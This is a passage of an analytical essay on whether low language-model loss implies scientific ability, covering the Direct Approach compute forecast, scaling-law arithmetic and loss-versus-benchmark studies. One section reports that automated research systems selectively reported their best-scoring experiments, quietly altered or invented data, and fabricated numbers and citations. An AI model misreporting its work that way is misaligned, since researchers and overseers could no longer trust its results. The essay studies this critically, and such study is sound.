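That method finds tokens that depend on distant text, which may not be the tokens that make a paper right or wrong. Experts would probably have to mark those in scientific text. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes a suitable check, in which the researcher writes a correct and an incorrect version of the same text, differing in a few pivotal tokens. The model should have lower perplexity on the correct version, and the pivotal tokens should account for most of the difference. Running this check on a derivation and a copy with one wrong sign would show whether the model can detect the mistake or merely assigns a higher probability to the wording around it.

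### Results that come from the world

The outcome reported for a drug trial depends on what happened to the patients. If nobody could predict it from the introduction and methods, that uncertainty is part of the entropy floor, not part of the gap between the floor and a model's loss.

Suppose that 30% of the drugs tested in some field work and that human papers always report the outcome correctly. A perfect mimic, whose mimicry gap is zero, also reports success in 30% of its papers, with believable doses, error bars and side effects. But it ran no trials, so its reported outcomes don't depend on whether the drugs work. Only 30% of the drugs it recommends work, the same as if they had been picked at random. A judge could not discover this by reading the papers, but one who repeated the trials would find that the mimic's papers reported the correct outcome 58% of the time and the human papers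 100%.

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable and learns the patterns in two people's messages without ever seeing the world they share. They argued that the octopus could never learn what the messages mean, as *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) recounts. That conclusion is disputed, but the drug trial example requires only the weaker claim that the octopus cannot report today's weather on land, however well it knows the language.

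AI systems that write papers sometimes invent results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test of automated research in which five of twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or made-up numbers. It also cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of deliberately fabricated papers.

Barnett partly anticipated the problem. In presenting the method, Barnett reduced research to writing good papers, arguing that papers which are truly good and not fraudulent must come from a process that carries out all the steps of research. That is reasonable, but it adds the condition that the papers are not fraudulent, and measuring loss on text cannot establish that.

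A better reply is to let the model propose an experiment, have a laboratory or a computer carry it out, and give the model the real results to interpret. A tester can likewise compute the loss on the design of a study and the discussion of its findings, leaving out the measurements. If the model matches the scientist on both parts, it lacks only equipment. The objection hardly affects mathematics, where everything needed to check a proof can be on the page. It matters most in fields such as medicine, where checking one number can take years.

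### The paper and the work behind it

A paper also leaves out most of what the scientist did, including failed attempts and the reasons for dropping them. A model could learn to write papers without learning to do the research behind them.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that run experiments and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task that the systems could not have seen in training, which was to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Both systems tended to report the experiments that scored best on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak, which makes a method look better than it is. Both also sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. A language model asked to detect such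 faults classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports later figures from the same line of work of 53.7% and 81.5%.

Research proposals can mislead in the same way. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea from either an expert or a language model. Before the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 and the human ideas at 4.83, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Afterward, the AI ideas had lost their lead, with a rating of 4.13 against 4.78, though this difference was not statistically significant.

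Liu treats peer review as a Turing test for scientists. In a similar test, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a team submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to a conference workshop. One passed, though the team's own reviewers thought none was good enough for the main conference. Referees judge whether a paper is good, whoever wrote it, so passing peer review is more direct evidence of quality than going undetected in the imitation game. But most referees see only the paper, so they can miss the same faults as any other reader.

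Reviewers had more information in *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The system produced 166 papers on AI at about $1,120 each, and volunteer researchers reviewed 140 of them with access to the code, logs and raw output. On a scale of 1 to 4, the papers averaged 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Reviewers reported integrity problems, such as unverifiable results and invented citations, in 39 of the 140. Tang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is contribution rather than polished writing, which suggests that the appearance of research is easier to imitate than its substance.

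Universities also judge scientists largely by their papers, which works fairly well because it is hard for people to write a convincing paper without doing the research. Writing such a paper is easier for a language model than doing the research, so its papers are weaker evidence of ability. Still, a system that kept producing papers whose claims held up when others tested them would need some way of arriving at true claims, whatever its logs looked like. Testers can also use text that records the research process, including false starts and corrections, such as laboratory notebooks, code histories and exchanges with referees. Faking the work would be much harder for a model that had to match scientists on these records. Scientists publish little of this material, so a developer might have to collect it.

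### Whose writing the model matches

Training text comes from millions of authors, few of them talented scientists. If such scientists wrote 1% of the test text, a model that imitated everyone else perfectly could have a gap of 0.9 nats on the scientists' papers and an overall gap of only 0.009 nats. The gap on the papers would be several times Chinchilla's gap on its general mix of text. A reader of Barnett's post had a related worry that once developers have trained on all the scientific papers they can get, training on more text of other kinds might keep reducing the average loss without making models better at science.

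A base model continues a text as its likely author would, so the prompt determines whom it imitates. If the prompt is the opening of a mediocre paper, the best prediction is more of a mediocre paper, even if the model could write a better one. A low loss therefore does not show how much of the model's ability a particular prompt will elicit.

Mixed authorship is less of an obstacle than it seems. Liu explains that we can treat a source with many styles as a collection of speakers, each with one style, and apply the theory to each speaker separately. Imagine a model that contains a perfect imitation of each of 1,000 equally common kinds of author and initially gives each kind equal probability. The probability it gives to a complete text is at least one-thousandth of what the right imitation alone would give. Its extra loss over the whole text is therefore at most $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats,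 which is less than 0.0007 nats per token over a 10,000-token paper. This extra loss occurs mainly near the start, before there is enough text to identify the author. A model trained on everybody can therefore in principle imitate one scientist almost as well as a model trained on that scientist alone. The tester has to measure the loss on the right papers and supply enough context to identify the author, perhaps one of the scientist's earlier papers.

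### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Sempere, who had doubts about the ergodicity assumption, also asked whether it covers the texts that people will write or all the texts they could write. The training data contains neither future texts nor merely possible ones. A model could closely match past science without being able to add anything to it.

If an ability rarely shows up in human text, it is hard to detect that a model lacks it. Suppose one paper in 1,000 is a breakthrough, and a model writes exactly as scientists do except that it produces breakthroughs 100 times less often. This adds 4.6 nats to the model's loss on each human breakthrough, but the average gap over all papers is only about 0.004 nats per paper. An ideal judge would need hundreds of papers to notice, more than most scientists write in a career. A test that covers only several papers therefore can't show that a model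 will make major discoveries, although these may account for much of the value of science.

One answer is that the argument is only that the model can do what the scientist does, and most talented scientists spend their careers on work less dramatic than breakthroughs. Another is to test the model on papers published after its training and score the important ones separately. The tester should look at the tokens that first state the discovery. Much of the paper follows from the discovery once the abstract has stated it, so a low loss on the remaining pages is evidence only of reading comprehension.

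*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of a model's ideas with the range of human ones, instead of rating ideas one by one. This could expose a model whose papers each look fine but keep returning to the same few themes. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture shows that a machine can go beyond what people have written, but not that a low loss is enough for this, because EQP searched for the proof by applying rules to equations and never learned to imitate text.

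### Why prediction can demand more than writing

These objections suggest that a good mimic might be less able than the people it imitates. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. A person can pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no known method can factor the product on existing machines.

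Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. Predicting a paper's results section from its methods section would require knowing how the experiment would turn out. A predictor also has to foresee the mistakes that people make without trying. Authors may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same reasoning to reject the common belief that a model can't become more intelligent than the smartest people who wrote its training text.

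If this is right, a model whose true gap is close to zero must be able to do some things that the people who wrote the text cannot. The second prime in the example has no entropy once the product is known, so a model that cannot factor has a gap there. This makes the test stricter than necessary, because a scientist's research doesn't require cracking codes, and a model could match that research long before it could predict such text. In practice, a floor fitted to models that cannot factor would include the loss from failing to factor as if it were unavoidable randomness, so a small gap above a fitted floor would not imply this extra ability.

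Readers objected that the essay shifts between two claims. The modest one is that human ability is not enough to predict all human text, so training continues to reward improvement beyond the human level. The bold one is that a language model's task is "harder than being an actual human". People also face tasks with no upper limit, such as understanding the physical world, but perform them only at a human level. Yudkowsky later accepted a reading close to the modest claim, that training on such a task does not guarantee that a system will stop at human competence.

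The difficulty of a task is also a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent's move is visible in advance but encrypted, a player who could break the encryption would predict every move and have a loss of zero. A model trained on this game would almost certainly just guess, with a loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats, and learn nothing about encryption. Similarly, a language model may reduce its loss by learning names, formats and turns of phrase long before it learns to predict an experiment's result.

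Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that imitation need not stop at human ability, but it only partly answers the objection about invented data. If known laws determine an experiment's outcome, a better predictor could work it out, so part of what looked like entropy was really a gap between the model and the best possible predictor. But even the best possible predictor can only assign probabilities to outcomes that depend on facts found nowhere in the text.

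### A checklist for the inference

Someone who claims that a model's loss shows it can do a scientist's research should be able to do the following:

1. **Name the ability.** Say whose research the model is supposed to match, in which field, and whether the claim includes rare discoveries or only ordinary papers.
2. **Use the right text.** Measure the loss on unseen papers by those scientists, with enough context to identify them, and estimate the entropy floor for the same papers. The error in the floor must be well below the gap being claimed.
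3. **Score the decisive tokens separately.** Have experts mark them before seeing the model's predictions, and include pairs of correct and incorrect versions.
4. **Test what the model writes.** Fix the prompt in advance, and give the model's own papers to the best human and machine judges available, who should be able to check proofs, code and citations. Report how often they are right, because 55% and 90% lead to very different conclusions.
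5. **Use enough papers.** Choose the number from the claim. A model that is hard to detect over five papers may still be much less reliable than the scientist.
6. **Check the claims against the world.** Supply real data or the means to collect it, and repeat a random sample of the experiments.
7. **Inspect the process.** Keep the logs and code, including those of failed attempts, and look for selective reporting and undisclosed changes to the data.

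## Forecasting the compute needed to reach a target loss

A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 10,000 tokens to recognize a model whose mimicry gap is 0.009 nats. Chinchilla's gap was 17 to 27 times larger, depending on the fit, so Barnett and Besiroglu asked how much computation it would take to train a model that reaches such a target. Their method, the Direct Approach, starts from the target gap and uses the Chinchilla scaling law to find the combination of model size and training data that reaches it with the fewest training operations (single additions or multiplications). That number of operations is the estimate of the compute needed.

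### From a gap to a training run

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $C = 6ND$ operations. For a fixed $C$, a bigger model means less data, and Hoffmann and colleagues worked out which split gives the lowest loss. At the best split, moving a little computation from data to size or back makes no difference to the loss, which requires

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

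With the published constants, this means that the size penalty $A/N^\alpha$ makes up 45% of the gap and the data penalty $B/D^\beta$ the other 55%. For a target gap $g$, the cheapest training run therefore has

$$N = \left(\frac{(\alpha+\beta)A}{\beta g}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad D = \left(\frac{(\alpha+\beta)B}{\alpha g}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Multiplying the two shows that $C$ grows as $g^{-(1/\alpha+1/\beta)}$, or $g^{-6.51}$. The gap is therefore proportional to $C^{-0.154}$, and halving it takes $2^{6.51}$, or about 91, times as much compute.

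For a gap of 0.009 nats, the size penalty has to be 0.0041 and the data penalty 0.0049. The first requires $N^{0.34}$ to be about 100,000, which makes $N$ about 510 trillion parameters. The second requires 370 quadrillion tokens. The training run comes to $1.1 \times 10^{33}$ operations, nearly two billion times what Chinchilla used. The replication by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a very different answer:

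| | Original fit, as published | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at Chinchilla's compute, with the best split (nats) | 0.240 | 0.156 |
| Extra compute to halve the gap | 91 times | 49 times |
| Parameters for a gap of 0.009 | 510 trillion | 260 trillion |
| Tokens for a gap of 0.009 | 370 quadrillion | 3.2 quadrillion |
| Operations for a gap of 0.009 | $1.1 \times 10^{33}$ | $5 \times 10^{30}$ |

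The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the original fit implies that reaching the target takes about 220 times as much compute as the replication does. In the replication, the gap starts smaller and shrinks faster as data grows. The replication's figure is also sensitive to the exclusion of five outlying training runs. With the constants Convergence Analysis lists for a fit that includes them, the compute requirement drops by roughly another factor of 20.

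To start from a compute budget instead of a gap, the best model size is

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Barnett and Besiroglu's report omits the outer exponent in $G$. The omission changes the best model size by only about a tenth with the original constants, but nearly doubles it with the replication's constants.

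They also describe the relationship between compute and distinguishing length as linear, but it is a straight line only on their chart, where both axes are logarithmic. Distinguishing length is inversely proportional to the gap, so it grows as compute to the power 0.154. Under the original fit, a tenfold increase in distinguishing length requires about 3.3 million times as much compute.

### Guessing the slowdown and the length

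Barnett and Besiroglu's forecast used a range for both the length and the slowdown, instead of the example values of 10,000 tokens and 50. Epoch staff's estimates of the slowdown run from 10 at the 15th percentile to 289 at the 85th. The length over which a model must pass as human before it could transform the economy runs from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens at the same percentiles. Epoch AI based the length on scientific papers, which it estimated at 5,600 tokens on average, because it considered automating science the most likely way for software to be transformative. The middle of the range is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four such papers.

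The required gap depends on the slowdown divided by the length, and the requirement for compute raises that ratio to the power 6.51. Modest disagreements about the inputs therefore become enormous disagreements about compute:

| Slowdown | Length (tokens) | Gap needed (nats) | Operations, original fit | Operations, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 | 3,129 | 0.16 | $7 \times 10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
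| 53 | 21,000 | 0.0045 | $1 \times 10^{35}$ | $3 \times 10^{32}$ |
| 10 | 141,714 | 0.00012 | $2 \times 10^{45}$ | $2 \times 10^{41}$ |

If the top row and the replication are both right, Chinchilla, trained with $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 2022, was already good enough.

If the two inputs are independent, the original fit gives a distribution with a median of about $10^{35}$ operations and an 80% range from $10^{26}$ to $10^{44}$. About 7% of the probability lies below $10^{25}$, roughly the size of the largest training run when Barnett and Besiroglu were writing. Transformative AI had not arrived, so they needed to move that 7% elsewhere. Cutting the distribution off at $10^{25}$ would have made the probability jump from zero just below that point to a substantial value just above it, even though a failure at $10^{25}$ is also evidence that $2 \times 10^{25}$ would not be enough.

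They instead modelled the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose yearly rate rises with the size of the largest training run. They took the prior for that rate from the original distribution, then updated it on the years that had passed without transformative AI. Epoch AI's later version summarizes that history as eight years at $10^{17}$ operations, two at $10^{23}$ and one at $10^{25}$. The update lowers the probability smoothly on both sides of $10^{25}$, and how smoothly depends on an exponent that Epoch AI chose to set at 0.3.

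### From operations to dates

Epoch AI then built an interactive model to estimate when someone could afford such a training run. It defines transformative AI as AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. For each year, the model projects the cost of the largest training run, the number of operations a dollar will buy, and the factor by which better algorithms will have reduced the operations needed. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, the number of operations needed to match that run's performance with 2023 algorithms. In each of many simulated futures, transformative AI arrives in the first year that effective compute exceeds a requirement drawn from the Direct Approach's distribution.

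Epoch AI's projection starts with a $61 million training run in 2023. Spending then grows until it reaches a cap of between 0.014% and 1.5% of gross world product. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI took the historical rate in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.5), with an 80% range from 0.244 to 0.775. It used another staff poll to adjust this rate for language models, and capped the total gain.

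Epoch AI also reduced the compute requirement, because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound and a forecast of dates needs a central estimate. It multiplied each requirement's distance from $10^{25}$, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of $10^{35}$ becomes about $10^{32}$. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as today's type of model stays dominant, but it gives no derivation for the fraction.

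The version published in 2024 gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. The probability is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI revised the inputs several times, and Convergence Analysis, which experimented with the tool that spring, reports a median of 2033. It tried several changes:

| Change to the inputs | Median year |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
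| Slowdown between 5 and 100, instead of 6.6 and 433 | 2039 |
| Required length ten times longer | 2057 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

Changes in the other direction had less effect and never brought the median earlier than 2025, because one of the model's assumptions is that $10^{25}$ operations were not enough. Convergence Analysis also ran Epoch's older notebook, which has different assumptions, and replaced the original constants with those from the replication's corrected curve fit. The median requirement fell from $10^{36}$ to $10^{34}$ operations, and the median year moved from 2054 to 2044.

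Epoch AI asks readers not to take these outputs as its considered view of when transformative AI will arrive, and Barnett's own dates were much later. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), he estimated that it would take about $10^{32}$ operations with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. After allowing for regulation, wars and errors in the model, he arrived at a median date of 2045.

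### An upper bound, if the curve holds

The requirement is an upper bound because a system can match scientists without imitating them, and because AI might transform the economy without automating science at all. Barnett and Besiroglu call the bound soft because it holds only for a given slowdown, length and scaling law. If any of these assumptions is too optimistic, the true requirement could exceed the bound.

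Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the scaling law to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, but under their constants, reaching the 0.009-nat target requires a model about 30,000 times larger. If the exponent of 0.154 were 10% lower beyond Chinchilla's scale, reaching the target would take about ten times more compute.

An error in the estimated floor, $E$, could affect the forecast more. If the loss of these models levelled off only 0.01 nats above the true entropy, no amount of compute would reduce the gap to 0.009 nats, and the supposed upper bound would be infinite. The existing data cannot rule this out, because the replication's standard error for $E$ is 0.03 nats.

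Convergence Analysis also asks whether a law fitted to general internet text applies to scientific writing. Barnett replies that scaling exponents have been similar for very different kinds of data, even where the other constants differ, so a forecaster can correct for the difference by adding, say, two orders of magnitude of compute. Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap, so this allowance is enough only if the gap for scientific papers is at most twice the gap for web pages.

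Data is a harder problem for the bound than Barnett's discussion suggests. Barnett notes that the optimal amount of data grows by only about half as many orders of magnitude as compute, and cites an estimate that low-quality internet text would sustain the trend until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. After that, developers could train on the same text repeatedly, or add video and machine-generated text. This is a fair answer for the next few rounds of scaling, but the target requires 3.2 quadrillion tokens under the replication, about 100 times what Microsoft AI used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. Under the original fit, it requires over 12,000 times what Microsoft AI used. Machine-generated text is also an odd solution, because a model trained to predict it learns to imitate other models, and the argument depends on a model that imitates people.

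Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that their inputs are guesses and call their estimate highly speculative. Its 80% range covers about 18 orders of magnitude, though they had criticized Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which compared AI training with biological evolution and the human brain, for spreading its probability over more than 20. They argue that experiments could narrow their range. They suggest measuring the slowdown and applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where one can compare the predicted upper bound with the compute that programs needed to play well. The method would fail this test if the predicted bound were lower than the compute good programs had needed.

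In March 2024, Epoch switched off the interactive model's controls but left the code available. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch said that year that it intended to put the corrected scaling law into the model, but the published description still uses the original constants. Barnett and Besiroglu do not appear to have published a reassessment of the method since. In answers to readers' questions that Convergence Analysis quotes, Epoch called the method "a theoretical framework that can hopefully inform AI timelines" and advised against relying on any particular number from it.

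### The forecast in December 2026

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, but Anthropic has given a rough figure. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him saying that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining, the only stage that the scaling law describes, took even less. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models may be exceptions that took more than $10^{26}$ operations.

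This is a smaller increase than Anthropic had led people to expect. According to a note by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, quoted in Willison (2025), the company told him in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It also told him that future models would be much bigger. But the increase is fairly close to what Epoch AI's model implied. The model's published specification has spending grow by 63% a year, so a $61 million run in 2023 becomes a run of about $260 million in 2026, which would buy $10^{26}$ operations even at 2023 prices.

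The Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute needed, so it is consistent with such capable models having needed less than a millionth of $10^{33}$ operations. To refute the bound, someone would have to train a model with $10^{33}$ operations and find that it still could not do the work. Nobody is close to running that test for the middle of Epoch's range. The bound is also a poor guide to safety, because a model trained with a tiny fraction of that compute might already have the ability in question.

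Most of the capability gained since 2022 has to come from somewhere other than raw compute, and Kaplan credits algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an algorithmic improvement as a shift of the whole curve to the left: the same capability now takes less compute, and the same compute buys more capability. In the scaling law this amounts to multiplying compute by an efficiency factor $m$,

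$$g \propto (mC)^{-0.154},$$

while $E$ stays where it is. A sixfold gain in efficiency lowers the gap by 24%, and it takes a 91-fold gain to halve it.

Sixfold a year is in fact the estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put many benchmarks on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. That is almost exactly the top of the 80% range that Epoch AI had assumed in 2023. Over four years it multiplies to about 1,300, against 40 at Epoch AI's central rate. For a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, the difference looks like this:

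| | With 2022 algorithms | After four years of sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (operations) | $10^{26}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Gap, original fit (nats) | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Gap, replication (nats) | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| Distinguishing length at a slowdown of 50, original fit (tokens) | 810 | 2,400 |
| Distinguishing length at a slowdown of 50, replication (tokens) | 1,400 | 5,100 |

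Using the replication's constants, a base model from late 2026 would pass for human over nearly the length of an average paper. If algorithms kept improving at this rate and training runs stayed at $10^{26}$ operations, models would reach the 0.009-nat target in about 2028 under the replication and 2031 under the original fit.

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not measurements. Ho and colleagues estimated progress on benchmarks, and some of that progress comes from post-training, which doesn't reduce the gap. Estimates of the rate also vary with what is counted. The essay *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a rate ten times higher. One reader objected that this result depends on including models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models caught up with them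 using unusually little compute.

Progress may not act as a single multiplier on compute. A new method could change the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$, saving more compute in large training runs than in small ones and making a curve fitted to the old method increasingly misleading. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, which is hard to reconcile with any constant rate of improvement. Nesov guesses that the year's new pretraining methods were equivalent to about three times as much compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects capabilities to improve faster still as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

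Transformative AI in Epoch AI's sense had not arrived by December 2026, which is evidence against part of the original distribution. Developers have reached an effective compute of $10^{29}$, and about a fifth of the distribution lies below that level, compared with 7% in 2023. The combinations to drop are those with a high slowdown and a short required length, which implied the earliest arrival of transformative AI. The evidence is weaker for models released in the past few months, because the economy would take time to respond to a model that was capable enough.

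The median of 2029 remains plausible. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If they are right, it will probably have taken between $10^{29}$ and a few times $10^{30}$ operations in 2023 terms, which is towards the low end of Barnett's range. Barnett would have been more wrong about the timing. He put the chance of transformative AI within four years of May 2023 at about 1%, because the world had too few chips to run a large AI workforce.

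However, Lifland and colleagues started from an estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI's own contribution, rather than from an extrapolation of loss. Epoch AI's model leaves out this feedback and extrapolates past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, as Barnett acknowledged when he called it conservative. An arrival in 2027 would therefore fit the Direct Approach's dates without confirming its central idea, that a model can do science once the gap is small enough.

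## Checking whether lower loss brings better performance on tasks

The Direct Approach infers ability from how hard a model's text is to tell from a person's. Researchers can skip that argument and compare the losses of existing base models with their scores on tasks. If scores follow the loss closely, a new model's loss predicts its scores. The loss at which the curve reaches the score of human experts is then a human-level loss for that task, and finding it requires no estimate of the entropy floor or of anyone's slowdown. The procedure is:

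1. Train a set of base models or collect published ones, with losses spread over as wide a range as possible. Copies saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints, can serve as extra models.
2. Measure each model's loss on new text related to the tasks, with the same context length for all, and divide by bytes or characters if the tokenizers differ.
3. Give every model the same tasks with the same prompts.
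4. Fit a curve of score against loss.
5. Use the curve to predict the scores of models left out of the fit, preferably those with the lowest losses, and compare the predictions with the real scores.

### One line through 31 models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, took the first four steps with 31 public base models from many developers. They matched three kinds of text with benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on similar subjects:

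| Ability | Text for measuring the loss | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | Five, including TriviaQA, HellaSwag and MMLU |
| Programming | 98 million characters of code, mostly Python | HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math and the mathematics part of MMLU |

All the text was the newest available, from June to October 2023. Every model had a context of 1,900 tokens, because the benchmark questions are short and a model that handles long documents well would otherwise have had an irrelevant advantage.

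Average scores rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. The Pearson correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean the points lie exactly on a falling line, and scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. Two models with unusual architectures, Mixtral-8x7B and Jamba, fitted the line as well as the others.

Three models from the Qwen family did better on mathematics than their loss predicted. They also gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in the GSM8K and MATH questions, which suggests that they had trained on some of those questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out when fitting the line for mathematics. DeepSeek's programming models also did better than their loss predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had trained on material similar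 to the benchmarks but could not confirm it.

The 3.1-point error was measured on the same models used to fit the line, so it is weak evidence of how well the line predicts new ones. A year later, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plotted newer programming models on the same three Python benchmarks and found no clear correlation. This was partly because base models often fail to answer in a form that the marking program can read. StarCoder2-3B, for instance, gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark, but only one after a short round of training on correctly formatted examples.

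Xuyang and colleagues gave all their models this training, then tested them on writing, explaining, repairing and reasoning about code in several languages. They measured loss on code from 2024 that the models had not seen. Loss now had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the overall score. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that equal falls in loss multiply the score by the same factor. If one fall raises the score from 20% to 30%, the next raises it to 45%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was part of this curve, which looks straight over a narrow enough range. Their curve cannot continue indefinitely either, because no score can exceed 100%.

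### A threshold in the loss

On some tasks, models make no progress until their loss is low enough. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. But a small model trained on plenty of data can outperform a larger one trained on less. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore used loss instead of size, calling an ability emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss do not.

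To test whether loss is the better measure, the team trained all its models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. It trained three large models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. It trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens each. The team used 12 benchmarks, half in English and half in Chinese.

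Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had read. For the three large models, the results fell into two groups:

| | Eight easier benchmarks | Four harder benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Trivia, reading comprehension, common sense | Examinations (MMLU and C-Eval), mathematics word problems (GSM8K in two languages) |
| Correlation between loss and score | −0.96 to −0.99 | −0.83 to −0.90 |
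| Course of the scores | Improve from the start | Stay at chance until the loss is about 2.2, then improve |

On MMLU, accuracy stayed around 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, until the loss fell to 2.2. Accuracy on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice questions, improved from the start, so the question format cannot explain the delay. Du and colleagues think MMLU improved later because it is harder. It requires knowledge of law, history, mathematics and other subjects, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

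A threshold in loss also explains why the model size at which an ability appears keeps changing. If the replicated Chinchilla scaling law described these models, a model trained on 30 billion tokens would need nearly 80 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, while one trained on 300 billion tokens would need only 2.7 billion. A researcher who trained every model on 30 billion tokens would conclude that only very large models can pass examinations.

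The number 2.2 applies only to this team's text and tokenizer, but the relation between loss and score also held for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Du and colleagues read those models' losses and scores from published charts. For each task, the points again lay on a single curve, except for some from the largest model early in its training.

### How a small fall in loss can transform long tasks

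Some researchers had argued that sudden improvements come from the way people score tasks. A worked example shows how this can happen. If a model's loss on the correct answer is $\ell$ nats, the probability that it gives that answer is $e^{-\ell}$. Now suppose a task takes $n$ steps, one decisive token settles whether each step is right, and a single mistake ruins the result. With a loss of $\ell$ on every decisive token, the chance of success is

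$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-n\ell}.$$

| Loss on each decisive token (nats) | Success at 1 step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When the loss on decisive tokens falls from 0.05 to 0.01 nats, success on a single step rises by only about four percentage points, but success on all 100 steps of a task rises from 0.7% to 37%. If one token in 50 is decisive and the loss on the others does not change, the average loss falls by 0.0008 nats per token, which few tests could detect.

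The logarithm of this imaginary model's success rate is $-n\ell$, which rises steadily as the loss falls, but someone who tests it only on 100-step tasks will see almost no progress for a long time and then a great deal. Scientific research also involves long chains of steps, so it can be hard to tell from scores on short questions how quickly a model is approaching the point where it can do research. The formula exaggerates the difficulty of long tasks for models that can check their work, since a programmer or an AI agent who runs the tests can fix a wrong step and carry on.

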